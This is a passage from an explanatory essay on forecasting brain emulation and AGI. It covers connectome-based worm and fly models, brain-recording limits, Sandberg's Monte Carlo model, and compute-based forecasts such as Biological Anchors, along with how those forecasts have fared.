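The other explanation is that hardly anyone was paid to work on it. Dalrymple left his worm project after about a year, and OpenWorm relied on a loose community. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who had long led OpenWorm, called for a dedicated institute. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. As of September 2025 neither plan had led to a dedicated organisation. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) again proposes the worm as a test bed, for what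 it calls "a first actual attempt".

The worm is also awkward to record. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance each second as it crawls, while its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons makes this point because critics of brain emulation often cite the worm. A small brain is not always easy to measure, and a fish that tolerates being held still under a microscope can be the better subject despite having hundreds of times more neurons.

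If neglect was the main cause, a well-funded team might finish emulating the worm within a few years, but if the main cause was the chemistry, the team could spend the money and discover that it needed still more measurements. No one has paid for the experiment that would show which explanation is right, so the worm's record is weak evidence that emulation is impossible or even extremely hard.

It is much better evidence against the forecasts. Kaufman's and Dalrymple's dates depended on somebody collecting a lot of data from living animals, using instruments that barely existed in 2011.

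### A fly model with one adjustable number

The fruit fly gives more support to the idea that wiring is enough. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 127,000 neurons using little besides the connectome and a predicted neurotransmitter for each neuron. Every neuron follows the same rules. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and spikes from other neurons change its input g:

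dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so without new spikes the input soon fades and the voltage returns to rest. A spike changes g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up or down depending on the neurotransmitter. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. By these equations, spikes arriving all at once would have to come through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, though repeated spikes could do it through fewer.

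The team took the other values from earlier work and tuned only the 0.275, so that activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis). Then they switched on different sensory neurons in the model and checked its predictions against living flies.

For example, earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. It did less well at predicting which types the fly needs for feeding on sugar, identifying three of the five that experiments had shown were required.

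The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop flies from feeding on strong sugar. This was unexpected because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as predicted.

A second test used the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in that circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although the connectome might suggest that both would, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The likely reason is that the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in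 a fly.

The team tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces a launch text from Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, that gives the model's accuracy as 95%. That figure may come from one large part of the study, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%.

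Accuracy is a poor measure for that test because only 14 of the 106 types of neuron moved the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. The positive predictions are more impressive. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and ten of them did, though it missed four others that also did. Excluding this test, the model's overall accuracy was 84%.

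Shiu and colleagues also tested whether the wiring was responsible by shuffling the connection strengths at random and activating the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. This is good evidence that for short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, the number of synapses and whether they excite or inhibit explain much of the response.

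The model's errors show where that stops working. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. In a real fly, many neurons fire all the time, and silencing an inhibitory neuron can make another neuron fire more. The team thinks this is why the model was wrong about a type of neuron called Phantom. The model was also wrong about Usnea, another type of neuron, which matters for feeding in real flies. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides impaired feeding in the same way as silencing Usnea, which suggests that Usnea acts partly through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

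Accounts differ on how much of the virtual brain was switched off. Schons writes that the team silenced most of it so that it would not interfere with feeding. In the published description, neurons are quiet by default, and even strong sugar signals activated only 455 of them, less than 0.4%. In a separate procedure, the team switched off the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which were needed to activate MN9. Either way, nearly all of the model was inactive during a feeding test, so the results provide little evidence of what the rest would do.

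### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder reported the company's claim under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. After about three days of attention on social media, Eon published a more careful account.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as combining published parts: the 2024 brain model, a model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints.

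The parts exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Food or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One pair of neuron types controls steering, another type sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. A neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups.

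| Part of the behaviour | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Activity spreading from taste or touch to command neurons | The connectome, with predicted neurotransmitters |
| How strongly a command neuron turns or speeds up the body | Settings that Eon's engineers chose by hand |
| The leg movements of walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate trained model, with little effect on behaviour so far |

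The lifelike walking in the video therefore reveals little about the connectome. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the body into the model at random, then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a fly, even though a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. All the learning happened in the added network, so a randomly connected brain could have done just as well.

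The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* collected other neuroscientists' reactions. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network might make Eon's fly walk, and that nobody could tell whether the real connectome did better without more published detail. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to the article, Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, but Eon's own account mentions only controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand.

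The criticism applies fully to the walking and less to the choice of behaviour. Whether sugar leads to feeding and dust leads to grooming depends on routes through the connectome, and the 2024 study had already tested parts of both routes in living flies. The best evidence for the wiring therefore predates the embodied fly. Eon could test how much the wiring contributes by shuffling the connectome in the embodied fly and checking whether it still finds food, cleans itself and eats. The company reports no such comparison in its account, though it does say that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

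### Predicting hidden brain activity

Lifelike movement is a weak test of a brain model because many different models can produce it. A stricter test is to record a brain's activity, hide part of the recording, and measure how well the model predicts the hidden part.

To set up this test for the zebrafish larva, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons once a second for about two hours while the fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Immer and colleagues trained a neural network on 70% of the recording, then tested it on hidden stretches from eight of the nine conditions and on all of the ninth. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, their model beat simpler methods when it was given only a short stretch of earlier activity, but lost that advantage when all the models were given more. In the ninth condition, it predicted the next second better than it predicted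 further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help.

A similar project in worms suggests how much data this approach needs. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms, and their models could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require roughly 8,400 worms if the trend in their results continued.

These models learn patterns from recordings and contain no connectome, so even with a perfect score they would be simulations, in the sense used here, not emulations. The fish test still matters because researchers later mapped the same fish's brain. With the draft map released in 2026, they can begin to test whether adding the fish's real wiring improves predictions of its activity.

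A smaller study gives some reason to expect that it will. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the zebrafish brain that helps control the eyes. Their very simple model, which set each connection's strength from its number of synapses, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Like the fly's feeding circuit, this system is well studied and has a known job, and parts of the brain with less obvious jobs may be harder to model.

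### Recording larger brains

Modellers would like to record every neuron at the speed of its spikes, but current methods trade coverage for speed:

| Animal | What researchers recorded | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | About 80,000 neurons, 80 to 90% of the brain | 1 |
| Zebrafish larva | 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, in one fish | Over 200 |
| Fruit fly | About 90% of the brain, too blurred to separate neurons | About 100 |
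| Mouse | About a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain | About 20 |

The slower methods track calcium, which rises after a neuron fires and takes time to fall. The fast zebrafish recording tracked voltage directly, which gives a fainter signal. Fly brains are also difficult to image because the air-filled tubes running through them scatter light.

Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Researchers can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements. Recording a whole mouse brain would therefore require a 700-fold improvement, and a human brain an 860,000-fold one. In the 1980s, researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second. Schons calls the progress since then a thousandfold, but his figures give 20,000-fold in about forty years, or tenfold every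 nine years. If that rate continued, it would take about 26 more years to reach the speed needed for a mouse brain and about 55 for a human brain.

Progress in recording neurons may not continue. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't image deep into a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons and his colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

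That leaves modellers of mammal brains hoping to infer a neuron's behaviour from a scan, as in the 2008 roadmap. The current plan is to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger ones. Scans that also show receptors and other proteins should help, as should knowing what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, and its neurons came to respond most strongly to many of the same stimuli as real ones. But nobody has yet shown that rules learned in a fish or a fly can set the parameters of a mouse brain model, and Schons calls the approach speculative.

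### Why the models can't learn

Nearly all of these models have fixed connections. A connectome records a brain at the moment of death, so it doesn't contain the rules of plasticity, which determine when each synapse strengthens or weakens. A modeller who wants a virtual fly to learn has to add those rules.

Those rules are hard to measure because electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both destroy the tissue. A laboratory can see a brain's synapses in full detail before or after the animal learns something, but not both. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a living animal. The rules probably also depend on brain chemistry, not only on which neurons fired and when, since sleep, stress and many drugs affect memory.

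Another approach is to train some animals, leave others untrained and map them all. If the groups differ consistently, the difference may be due to learning. This would be hard with only a few worms, because natural variation in their connections could hide a small change from training. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes mapping 100 worms to find out how much they vary.

Mistakes in the rules also compound over time. If a model strengthens a synapse by 1% too much each time it changes, and nothing corrects the error, the synapse will be 2.7 times too strong after 100 changes. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses within limits, which a model would also have to get right. A model with fixed connections avoids this problem and may be good enough to study how a fly feeds.

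### Whether this assumption failed most

Turning a wiring map into a working model has the worst record of any step in the forecasts. The cautious forecast for computing power was roughly right, and the cost of mapping has fallen greatly. But forty years after the first worm connectome, no one has turned a map of any animal's nervous system into a model that reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour, let alone its learning.

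Most of that record comes from the worm. A complete map of an adult fly's brain has existed only since 2024, which is too short a time to call efforts to model the fly a failure. The approach hasn't been tested in mammals because no mammal's brain has been completely mapped. A lack of money also partly explains the long delay in modeling the worm.

The assumption that a working model would soon follow the map and the computer was wrong. But the scientific idea behind it, that a neuron's structure and connections reveal much of what it does, looks stronger than it did in 2008. Otherwise, a model with one adjustable number would not have predicted which neurons make a fly feed. The next test is whether a model of a whole fish or worm brain can predict what happens when researchers silence neurons it was never fitted to. If one succeeds, Schons's forecast of a small-animal emulation by 2034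 would become much easier to believe.

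## How separate delays combine into one date

A human emulation requires a scan of a whole human brain, a way to turn the wiring map into a working model, and a computer that can run the model. It can't be built until the last of these is ready. In 2014 Sandberg built this rule into a forecast that has become one of the most quoted in the field.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs produced three dates, and emulation arrived on the latest of them:

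arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

T_hardware is the year when a project can afford a computer that runs the emulation in real time. T_scanning is the year when somebody can scan a human brain in enough detail, and T_neuroscience is the year when researchers can turn such a scan into a running model. The random values came from these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
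| Level of detail needed | A bell curve centred near level 5 (electrophysiology), with a spread of one level |
| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to past prices, flattening by about 2100 |
| Start of serious research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Scanning | About 10 years after the start, with a standard deviation of 10 years |
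| Neuroscience | After the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The program generated a different computing future in each run by fitting a new curve to points drawn at random from the historical record. By 2100, the middle 90% of the curves spanned 37 orders of magnitude, and at the top of that range one dollar bought 3 × 10^52 operations a second. Sandberg cites an estimate that a kilogram of matter, storing one bit per atom, could perform at most 10^40 operations a second. These impossible futures probably have little effect on the forecast, because hardware arrives early in them and one of the other two dates determines the result.

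For scanning, Sandberg used the effort to read the human genome as a guide. He had no such guide for neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to estimate. Researchers could compare it with similar projects only once they knew what kind of problem they faced, which he wrote would be "too late to be useful". The 30-year spread is therefore a guess, and he acknowledges that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

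Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter of these runs and by 2080 in three-quarters, but before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Some later writers attribute the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap, but the roadmap calculated when people could afford the hardware and gave no median date for emulation itself.

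All these dates come from runs in which emulation arrives. In 20% of the runs, computers never became fast enough. If we count those runs too, the date by which half of all runs succeed moves to around 2070. Sandberg also assumed that the scan interpretation problem has a solution, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that it doesn't.

He tried two other versions, one with price data from the economist William Nordhaus and one in which computing power grows exponentially forever:

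| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Endless exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Hardware never fast enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |

The Nordhaus version fails in 51% of its runs, so it has no date by which emulation is more likely than not, even though it looks like the most optimistic of the three judged by medians alone.

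### A floor under the price of computing

The economist Robin Hanson welcomed the model but objected to its S-shaped curve. When such a curve flattens, the price of computing permanently stops falling. If that price is still too high for emulation, growing a brain in a body will always be cheaper than running one on a machine. Hanson found this wildly implausible. He could believe that prices would fall more slowly, but not that they would stop falling forever while still far above the cost of a biological brain. The biological brain is itself probably far from the cheapest possible design. He also complained that the money available for a project never grows in the model, as if the economy had stopped growing.

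He was right about the money. The model caps the computing budget at $1 billion, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. At the rate supercomputers have been getting cheaper, a $10 billion budget would bring the hardware date forward by about six years.

Replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential one removes the floor, so every run eventually succeeds, as Hanson would expect. But the median arrival is 51 years later than in the main version, because an exponential curve has to follow the slow average of the whole historical record, while an S-shaped one can follow the faster growth after 2000. So even if Hanson is right that the floor is implausible, 2064 isn't necessarily too late. The choice between these two curves, both fitted to past prices, moves the date by more than the 27 years between the model's quartiles.

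### Waiting for the slowest part

Suppose a chip designer, a microscope builder and a neuroscientist each say that their part has a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. It is tempting to conclude that emulation has a 50% chance by 2040 as well. If the three parts are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If mind uploading needs three parts, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. For an even chance of having all three, each part needs a 79% chance of being ready. If each part's date follows a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years, that happens in about 2048. With ten such parts, it happens in about 2055, even if a separate expert on each part correctly gives 2040 as its median date.

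The penalty shrinks when the parts tend to arrive together. For instance, a large grant might speed up both scanning and neuroscience. In Sandberg's model, those two share a starting date. If all three parts always arrived in the same year, the chance of having them all by 2040 would return to 50%.

Leaving out a requirement tends to make a forecast too early for the same reason. Sandberg's model sets no limit on spending for scanning, though Schons estimates that mapping a first human brain would cost about $100 billion. The model also ignores the cost of energy, and in some runs a single emulation uses more electricity than the world was producing when Sandberg wrote. Another simplification, requiring the emulation to run in real time, makes the date later, because a project that accepted a slower emulation could finish sooner.

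Which part comes last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers should be able to emulate small animals years before they can emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg expects that the field might seem to make no progress for a long time and then succeed suddenly. The worm and the fly seem to be waiting on neuroscience, since computers have been fast enough for both for years. But after a breakthrough in either, researchers would still have to scan a human brain, so human emulation seems unlikely to arrive without any warning.

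### Slipping without a mistake

A forecast date can move later even though the forecaster got nothing wrong. Imagine a technology with a constant 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) = 34 years

If the chance is 2% a year, the median wait is 34 years, so a forecaster in 2026 names 2060. If nothing has happened by 2036, the chance and the median wait are the same, so the forecaster names 2070. The date has moved ten years in ten years, a slip rate of 1, even though both forecasts were correct.

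Most people forecasting emulation expect progress to build up, so a bell curve may describe their beliefs better than a constant yearly chance of success. Suppose the curve is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years. If 2050 passes without success, the earlier half of the curve drops out and the median of what remains is about 2057. If 2057 also passes without success, the median moves to about 2062.

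This forecaster gave emulation a 50% chance of arriving before 2050, in which case nobody would have reason to push the date back. The forecast slips only in the other half of cases. A list of technologies that don't exist yet will therefore be full of receding dates even if every forecaster judged the odds perfectly. A test for bias would also need to include the technologies that arrived early.

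This excuses some of the missed uploading dates. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance of a simulated worm by June 2014, which left about one chance in four of a miss. But he also gave 99.8% for January 2020, which left only a 1-in-500 chance, so that miss is strong evidence that he was far too confident. Markram made a promise without giving odds.

Sandberg's model is much harder to disprove. Its probability of emulation before 2040 is so low that fourteen more years without an emulation would be hardly any evidence against it.

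### When serious research starts

The model's most questionable assumption may be the starting date. Sandberg knew that laboratories were already mapping small pieces of brain in 2014, but he used "start" to mean a switch from exploratory work to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. He assumed this switch would come at a random time within 30 years. If every year from 2014 to 2044 is equally likely, the average start is 2029.

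If the switch had not happened by 2026, the remaining possible years run from 2026 to 2044 and average 2035. The expected start has moved six years later over twelve years, a slip rate of 0.5. Someone who reran the model in 2026 might instead allow another 30 years from that date. The average would then be 2041, a slip rate of 1, and anyone who kept doing this would always expect research to start in fifteen years. The date of emulation would move less, because hardware was the last requirement met in most runs, but a later start makes neuroscience or scanning more likely to delay it.

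The switch has arguably happened for mapping, since E11 and the NIH are both working towards a map of a whole mouse brain, but nobody has started anything comparable for interpreting the maps. The model can't represent this difference because it gives both kinds of research the same starting date.

Too few people work on brain emulation to suggest an industrial effort. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past twenty years, split among many small academic grants. That figure may be too low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, repeats it but notes that it has no source and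 that an AI model gave an estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion. As a guess, the essay puts spending on emulation specifically in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

At $30 million a year, the field would take more than three years to spend the $100 million that Schons wants for a fly or a fish. The $1 billion for a mouse would take 33 years, and $10 billion, the bottom of his range for a human, would take over 300. His dates are possible only if the budget grows many times over.

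Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives an idea of the usual scale of funding. It describes two days near Oxford at which thirty researchers proposed projects and voted for the best ones, which won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million, about a thousandth of what Schons estimates for a first human map.

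Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a complete worm project would cost about $10 million. For a human emulation, they think governments, charities and companies would have to form a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project or the particle physics laboratory CERN. They place this "in about a decade or more", so in the mid-2030s at the earliest, which is close to the 2035 average for a start that hasn't happened yet.

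But somebody has to decide to form such a coalition, so its date isn't really random. Funders will probably want to see a convincing emulation of a fly or fish first. A better model would let the human project's start date depend on the results in smaller animals. One clear success might bring the project forward by years, and without one it might never start.

### If advanced AI comes first

The 2023 workshop took place partly because many people had begun to expect AGI sooner. The organisers wondered whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough for it to help make AI safe. The 2026 essay turns this around and argues that AGI will almost certainly come first and that emulation will follow with its help. Without AGI, its author thinks human emulation is decades away. With it, the wait would be at least about a year:

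| Step | Time needed | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Staff or robots must fix, slice, swell, stain and photograph the tissue |

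These steps come one after another, so their times add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay's very optimistic estimate is about six months, and its realistic estimate is more than a year. A cautious team might also want to try the method on monkeys before destroying a human brain, because the brain could not be scanned again if the first scan missed an important molecule.

AI could help most with work done on computers. Tracing neurons and proofreading the traces would become almost free. AI could also pick the most informative experiments and might replace some of them with simulations of the molecules in a synapse, though these simulations now cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement than a physical experiment.

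Speeding up part of a project has a limited effect on the whole:

time with AI = physical work + computer work / speed-up

Say a project needs 5 years of physical work and 15 years of work at a computer. An AI that did the computer work 100 times faster would cut the total from 20 years to just over 5. An AI that did it 1,000 times faster would save less than two additional months.

Money can shorten some of the physical work, because many microscopes can photograph different pieces of a brain at once. The essay estimates that a one-year human scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan four times as many. Both figures assume combining the fastest microscopes with tissue preparation good enough for tracing neurons, which nobody has done yet. With the method laboratories have demonstrated, a one-year scan would need about 900,000 microscopes. The chemical preparation takes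 several weeks regardless of the number of machines.

A year is best read as a minimum. The calculation assumes superintelligent AI, which may come some time after AGI, and about $10 billion for equipment. It is also unclear how many measurements researchers would need to learn the rules by which synapses change. A million would cost about $100 million, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Someone would also have to run an upload and watch it to check that errors in those rules don't change its character. At five times real speed, about the fastest the author thinks feasible, simulating a year of mental life would take ten weeks.

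Schons expects less from AI. He points to dozens of interdependent steps and to laboratory skills that take years to learn. He also thinks an accurate model of a neuron might turn out to require hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. But his late-2040s date doesn't assume an AI that can run the whole programme, so the two views conflict less than their dates suggest.

If the essay is right, the date of uploading depends mainly on the date of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and compute-based models give central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Adding a year or two to either gives a date well before Sandberg's 2064 or the Metaculus median of 2073.

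The Metaculus forecasters may expect a much longer gap between AGI and emulation, or they may doubt that anyone will pay for emulation. The essay estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior professional, and that AI would do the same work for far less than either. There would then be few commercial reasons to build an emulation, though some people would surely want uploading for its own sake.

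If a forecast assumes that uploading depends on AGI, any error in the AGI date also carries over to the uploading date. If AGI arrives ten years later than expected, uploading will probably be ten years late too, unless neuroscientists manage it without AGI.

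## How compute-based AGI forecasts work and how they have fared

If uploading has to wait for AGI, forecasts of when it will arrive depend on forecasts of AGI. The best-known AGI forecasts use the same kind of calculation as the 2008 roadmap.

### Moravec's and Bostrom's dates

A popular starting point was Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, that matching a whole brain would take 10^14 operations a second. In the late 1990s he extended the price trend and correctly predicted that this much computing power would be cheap in the 2020s. It now costs about $3,000, based on the price and low-precision speed of an H100 chip.

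Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he imagined simulating every neuron. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations a second. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. Computers therefore had to double in speed about six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the upper one. Bostrom dated both under two rates of doubling:

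| Operations a second | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it by October 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 | The fastest machines passed it in about 2018 |

Both hardware forecasts were good, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. Bostrom had not said it would, because he knew it also needed software. He made what he called a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them.

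They didn't, but AI researchers managed without. Bostrom had mostly set aside backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, because it worked for a few thousand neurons but seemed to scale badly. The software breakthrough came in 2012, the year he had guessed, when a much larger network called AlexNet, trained by backpropagation, beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin. Today's largest models still learn that way.

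His paper made the case for superhuman AI by about 2033, though in 2008 he added that he gave it less than a 50% chance by then. Neither claim can be called wrong yet. Two other early forecasts also remain open. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

### Inside Biological Anchors

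Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to run a brain-like program. Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, dealt with training, which takes far more computing. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

Her anchors were six guesses at the computing needed:

| Anchor | What it assumes |
|---|---|
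| Lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a human brain does while growing up |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a network about as powerful as a brain on tasks that last seconds or minutes |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks that last hours or days |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks that last months or years |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
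| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Taken at face value, this anchor implied that AGI was very close. The evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude higher, and most of its total comes from nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*.

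According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

Task length matters because a network learns from feedback. If it has to finish a task before finding out how well it did, a longer task makes every lesson more expensive. In simplified form, the neural network anchors use this formula:

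training computing = F × H × N

Training takes F × H × N operations, where F is the number of operations the network does per second, H is the length of a task in seconds, and N is the number of tasks it must practise on. Suppose F is 10^15 and N is 10^13. Training then takes 10^28 operations with one-second tasks, 3.6 × 10^31 with one-hour tasks, and about 3 × 10^35 with one-year tasks. The requirement varies by more than seven orders of magnitude for the same brain.

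To estimate when anyone could afford this, Cotra projected how much companies would spend on training, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and found that the newest needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The computing required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year.

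Cotra used a slower rate, about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could tune algorithms directly for a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The resulting median was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040, a slip rate of −5, partly because she changed the event she was forecasting. In 2020 she pictured an AI able to do almost anything a remote worker can. Two years later she thought an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could help build the rest. She also thought such an AI could learn to do this research from fairly short tasks, which lowers H.

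In 2023, Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the research that produces better AI. He measured progress in effective compute, the computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His central estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about even odds that AI would cross that gap in under three years. His model's median date for AGI was 2043.

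### Checking the growth rates

The growth rates assumed in the 2043 and 2050 forecasts can already be checked. The blogger Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model and on Epoch AI's measurements.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close. They did not account for companies letting training runs go on for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they expected.

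In Alexander's comparison, 3.6 is both the forecasters' growth rate for effective compute and the measured rate for physical computing alone. Dividing the forecasters' 3.6 by 1.3 gives their expected growth in physical computing, about 2.8-fold a year.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the time needed to cover it is:

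years = 12 / log10(g)

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years to cross | Date from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Physical computing corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her full model gave some weight to much higher compute requirements and assumed that spending growth would eventually slow.

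At the measured rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only one year, compared with almost two at Cotra's rate.

### What AGI needs is still a guess

Alexander writes that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Crox, who did the calculation, says he used slightly different rates from Epoch's. He raised the growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model to about 12-fold, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also changed the requirement.

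Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox replaced this with 2 × 10^32. He started from the AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27, and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Then he used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating a small share of tasks to automating all of them.

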